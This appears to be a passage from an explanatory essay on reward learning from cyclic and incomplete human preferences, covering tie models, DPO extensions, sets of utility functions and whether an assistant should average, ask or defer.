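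The choice between these methods matters less when the cyclic part is small. Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and NLHF then give nearly the same policy, which is close to the one RLHF gives with a score based on average preference. In both methods, the first round of training approximately reproduces the RLHF policy, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. A developer could therefore measure the cyclic part first to decide whether a more complicated method is worth using.

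### Which cause produced the cycle?

General preference models and NLHF treat the observed majorities as correct. If a cycle comes from how people were asked, these methods build that error into the AI model.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a medical question, each slightly longer and slightly less accurate than the one before. Between neighbouring answers, they overlook the small difference in accuracy and choose the longer one. Between the first and the last, they notice the difference and choose the first. This is Tversky's pattern again. If the majorities are equal, the Nash policy will give the least accurate answer a third of the time. A rater with a fact-checking tool might prefer the more accurate answer in all three comparisons, so the developer should change the question or give raters more help, and check whether the cycle remains.

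Uneven attention can distort reward learning even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C, but only B's advantage over C is easy to see. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. Every majority prefers the better option, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. A general preference model would keep A ahead of B, but it would still record A's advantage over C as smaller than B's.

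Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't show whether a nearly even split means that two responses are about equally good or that raters missed an important difference. Collecting enough labels to learn which response is better is expensive even when the developer knows how much attention raters paid. If raters pay half as much attention to a small difference, the developer needs about four times as many labels.

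If the cycle comes from pooling people who disagree, there is no fault to correct, and the developer has to choose a compromise, such as the Nash policy or the Borda count. The Nash policy mixes the responses, so each of the three raters would get her favourite a third of the time and her least favourite just as often. If the developer can find out the hidden context that distinguishes the raters, she can fit separate scores for each group. The cycle then disappears, and everyone can have the response they rank first. This isn't possible when everyone must get the same answer, for example when an AI model has to have one policy on what it will refuse to do.

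The remaining case is a person whose own preferences are cyclic. Suppose she prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, and her answers stay the same after she sees the conflict and when the elicitation method changes. Whichever response she gets, she would rather have another. If an assistant charged for revisions and kept offering her a draft she preferred to her current one, she would keep paying to go around the cycle (a money pump).

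An equal mixture favours none of the three, but she will still want to exchange whichever one is drawn. Her three answers also don't show whether she would want a random draw. The developer could show her all three responses together and ask which one to use. The flat hunter's rule of taking whichever flat wins on two criteria out of three gives no answer when all three flats are available, so she would have to decide which criterion matters most. Her choice wouldn't prove that any of the earlier answers was a mistake, but it would show what the assistant should give her when all three are possible.

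## How should reward learning handle options people cannot rank?

Unlike a rater with cyclic preferences, who has an answer to every comparison, a rater who can't rank two responses has no answer to give. The standard procedure, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, still requires her to pick one.

Suppose a novelist asks an AI model for comments on a weak first chapter. Response A lists the faults bluntly, and response B is kinder but vaguer. Response A+ is A with one more useful example and a slightly softer opening. A rater scores all three out of ten.

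| Reply | Helpfulness | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| B | 4 | 7 |

She can see that A+ is better than A, but she can't rank either against B because she has no settled view of how much helpfulness a point of tact is worth.

Suppose she has to pick, and chooses A+ over A 90% of the time and flips a coin for the other two pairs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B a reward halfway between those of A and A+, and predicts that A+ will beat B 64% of the time. Training will then favour A+ over B, although she has no such preference.

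*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a forced choice can make a perfectly rational person look error-prone. The paper assumes that she weighs her standards differently each time she chooses. If every weighting of helpfulness against tact is equally likely, she will pick reply A+ over reply A every time, but over reply B only 54% of the time. With equal weights, A+ leads both by 0.35 points, so a model that gives each reply a single score predicts that she will pick A+ equally often against either, and must treat her wavering over B as error. An AI assistant that makes this mistake and is certain it knows what she wants has no reason to let her overrule it.

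### What happens to the answer "I can't compare them"

Raters used to be able to say that they couldn't compare two options. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips and let them say that one was better, that both were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare.

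Later work often records indifference and uncertainty as the same answer. The middle label in *Beyond Binary Preferences* covers both responses that seem about equal and cases where the rater is unsure which is better. One of the prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tells an AI judge to declare a tie in either case. Other researchers discard ties, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does when comparing two AI models. That is reasonable if the only question is which model wins more often. But if 60 raters out of 100 can't compare two responses, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second, discarding the 60 makes it look as though 75% of raters prefer the first.

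People often decline to pick a winner when they are allowed to. On a website where visitors vote between AI models' answers, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Many ties probably reflect indifference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 such contests, and found that draws were more likely on the easiest and the most objective questions, where both models can be right. The most subjective questions were more likely to produce a winner. However, these voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they may have known what they wanted, such as how much tact. A paid rater who judges replies to a stranger knows less about what that person wanted.

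### Why a tie option is not enough

Statisticians have had models of ties for more than fifty years. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below a threshold, α. If d is A's score minus B's, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. Both models make ties most likely when the scores are equal.

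*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both tie models into DPO, which trains an AI model directly on comparisons. It uses settings at which responses with equal scores tie half the time, so α is about 1.1 in Rao and Kupper's model. Suppose A and B have equal scores and A+ beats A 90% of the time. Both tie models must then predict that A+ also beats B 90% of the time, because they use only the difference in scores. They therefore always predict the result of the small-improvement test that indicates indifference, but a rater who can't rank A and B will probably still be undecided between A+ and B.

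The model can fit her answers somewhat better by placing B between A and A+, as Bradley-Terry did. It then predicts that A+ beats B 63% of the time. But this placement would also fit poorly if a larger improvement to A still left her undecided.

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO, but not with either of their new versions of DPO, which learn to bring the scores of tied responses closer together. This suits the tied pairs in the experiment, which the researchers selected because an automatic measure scored the two responses almost the same. It may not suit pairs of very different responses that human raters can't compare. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, and suggests that ties labelled by people could improve the results further.

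*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, turns each overall tie into two training examples, one favouring each image, because tied images often have complementary strengths. The paper reports smoother training and more consistent gains. But if the model gives each image only one score, the two opposite labels have the same effect as an even split. The model needs more than one score per image to learn that each is better in a different way.

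### Ranking only what every function agrees on

Decision theory offers a more direct way to represent someone who can't rank everything. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume preferences are complete. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Karni and Vierø 2022, *Comparative Incompleteness*) and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Aumann showed that a single utility function can respect all of a person's preferences, but it will also rank pairs that she doesn't. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed how a set of utility functions can represent exactly the rankings she has. One option ranks above another only if all the functions agree, a rule that Nielsen and Rigotti later used for gambles.

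Suppose the rater thinks helpfulness should count for between 30% and 70% of the total, with tact making up the rest. Each weighting in that range is one function in her set.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.50 | 4.79 | 6.10 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.85 | 5.50 |
| 70% | 6.50 | 6.91 | 4.90 |

Every weighting ranks A+ above A, but the weightings differ on whether B is better than either. Averaging the functions gives the middle row, which still ranks A+ above B. She would stay undecided between A and B until both of A's scores rose by more than 1.6 points.

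The size of this gap determines whether a small improvement settles the choice. If she thought helpfulness should count for between 47% and 60%, every weighting would put A+ above B. Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness by the width of such a range. For a gamble, the range runs from the highest sum of money a person would definitely turn down in favour of the gamble to the lowest sum she would definitely take instead. They also propose payment schemes that reward people for reporting the range honestly.

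### Learning more than one score

To learn such a set, a developer needs answers that a single score would not produce. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the rater give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Their model has a separate score for each standard. With two standards, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's leads on each. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its strength:

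| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| first is better | (d₁ + d₂) / 2 |
| second is better | −(d₁ + d₂) / 2 |
| equal | α |
| incomparable | γ × \|d₁ − d₂\| / √2 + β |

Here α is the rater's general tendency to call options equal, β is her general tendency to call them incomparable, and γ is her sensitivity to conflict between the standards. If α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, she calls A and B incomparable 78% of the time and A+ and B 80% of the time, but A+ and A only 19% of the time. Improving A slightly doesn't settle the choice between it and B, and a tie model can't represent this pattern. With only one standard and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's.

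Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind about sufficiently varied options reveal each option's total score but less about its parts. With two standards, the learner can't tell which is which. It also can't tell how strongly they conflict, because a larger conflict with a lower γ predicts the same answers. With three or more standards, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. The developer must also know the number of standards in advance. They illustrate the method only in a small grid world, so nobody yet knows how well it works with human raters.

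The model also assumes that "incomparable" always indicates a conflict between standards. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer "incomparable" because the request is ambiguous or they lack information. In those cases, the model would infer a conflict that doesn't exist.

Benavoli and colleagues let people keep both options when neither is better. In a simulation with 100 choices, their method recovered two hidden utility functions well enough to reproduce the choices. But someone with only one standard may also keep both options if she can't perceive the difference, so here too a developer would need to include some larger improvements to tell the two cases apart.

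Keeping several reward functions is technically feasible even for large AI models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes several reward functions that share most of one neural network. It uses them to represent differences between people, but the same structure could represent one person's conflicting standards.

### What to do when the functions disagree

A set of reward functions still rules out A, because A+ is better whatever the weights. To choose between A+ and B, an AI model could ask the user, offer both, keep to a default or pick one at random.

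Asking works best if the question supplies what the person needs to rank the options. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) selects comparisons on which its candidate reward functions disagree. In most of 12 simulated tasks, this method did at least as well as the others tested, though it did much worse in two. But the simulated rater always had a true ranking to report. Someone who can't rank A+ and B will learn nothing from seeing them again. Asking the novelist whether she is about to submit the chapter or is thinking of giving up writing would be more useful, since her answer may help both her and the AI model judge how much tact matters.

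A chatbot can easily offer both replies, though this gives the user more to read, but a self-driving car can't take two routes. Picking at random avoids favouring the same standard every time, but a user who asks twice may get contradictory advice. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the assistant can defer to the person, who keeps the status quo unless the assistant's proposal is better by all her standards.

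Another, more cautious option is to lower the reward wherever human annotations vary, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does, so that the AI system doesn't pursue disputed rewards too hard. This makes sense if the variation comes from error, but it can go wrong if it comes from a real conflict between standards. Suppose a bland fourth reply, C, scores 5 for both helpfulness and tact. If the learner takes each reply's average and subtracts a quarter of the gap between its two scores, C gets 5.0, B gets 4.75 and A+ gets 4.5. C wins, even though at every possible weighting at least one of A+ and B is better. Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this by keeping only options that come first under at least one function. A weaker rule, which keeps any option that no single rival beats on every standard, would keep C.

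### Is she only uncertain?

Many researchers would say that the rater has a complete ranking but doesn't know it yet. On this view, the learner should assign a probability to each possible weighting and choose the reply with the highest average score. If weights of 30% and 70% on helpfulness are equally likely, A+ averages 5.85 and B averages 5.50, so the learner chooses A+.

This approach doesn't stop the learner from asking. If it learned the right weight first, it would choose B in one case and A+ in the other, averaging about 6.5 points. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than about 0.65 points. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if asking carries no penalty and the person makes no mistakes, an assistant that is uncertain about her single utility function always does best by deferring to her.

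The two views lead to different behavior if the rater thinks carefully and still says she can't rank the replies. A learner that averages will go back to A+, while one that takes her answer literally will treat both replies as acceptable.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) defend taking people literally when they say they cannot rank two options. They argue that a person's preferences derive from her values and reasons, which sometimes do not settle a choice. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. There may be no exchange rate between freedom and security for the learner to discover. They think a good assistant should help such a person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. An AI system that averages might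 instead steer people towards a particular career or form of society before they have formed a preference.

Defenders of averaging can appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that the members of a group share the same beliefs, and that they and the decision-maker all have complete preferences that obey expected utility theory. If the decision-maker also respects every unanimous preference, it must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Drago and colleagues note that one person's standards are much like the members of a group, so the same argument would give her standards fixed weights. But the theorem assumes that the decision-maker's preferences are complete, so it can't show that they should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption, and add that the money-pump argument for it depends on disputed rules about how people may respond to a series of trades.

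Averaging is also defensible in practice when both replies are acceptable, because choosing A+ for one novelist does her no wrong even if the weights behind the choice are arbitrary. Arbitrary weights are a bigger problem when an AI model applies them to millions of people, or to decisions much more serious than comments on a chapter. Karni and Vierø describe a patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70% quality of life and another that offers 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, so a system that maximised this product would recommend the first treatment to everyone, including patients who see no such exchange rate between length and quality of life.

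Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as shopping for groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. The students who ranked headsets also became more consistent as the session went on, which suggests that some incompleteness is temporary. In such cases, an average can be a reasonable forecast of what someone will decide, but not if she has the facts, has had time to think and still can't rank the options.

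### Indecision, effort and defaults

A learner that keeps more standards can rank fewer pairs of responses. If it accepts every possible weighting of the standards, it can rank a pair only when one response scores higher on all of them. When scores on the standards are independent, this happens for 50% of pairs with two standards, 12.5% with four and 0.2% with ten. A developer therefore has to limit the number of standards or the range of weights, and either limit partly reintroduces the judgement that the rater declined to make.

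Raters may also use "cannot compare" to avoid work. The people who gave such answers in the experiments with gift cards and word-of-the-day gambles didn't seem to be saving effort, but they weren't paid by the comparison, as a rater might be. A developer can check by including some pairs like A and A+. A rater who often says she can't compare those is probably careless or doesn't know enough to judge. It would also help to offer separate answers for "equally good", "I don't know enough" and "each is better in a different way", and to ask raters who choose the last one what each response does better. Explaining this takes longer than picking a winner, so raters would have no incentive to choose that answer to save time, although the extra work might also discourage honest answers.

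If the AI model keeps to a default whenever its reward functions rank the options differently, whoever sets the default decides all the cases that people couldn't. With weights between 30% and 70% and B as the default, novelists get gentle comments until a reply like A improves by more than 1.6 points on both standards. If A is the default, B has to improve by the same amount to replace it. Karni and Vierø find the same inertia in a model of investment, where people with more incomplete preferences leave their portfolios unchanged through larger price changes.

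Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that society should decide collectively what counts as good assistance, but a developer has to choose a default before that happens. She can at least let users change it, and start some users with gentle comments and others with blunt ones. If most users in both groups keep the style they started with, she should not treat that as evidence of what they prefer.
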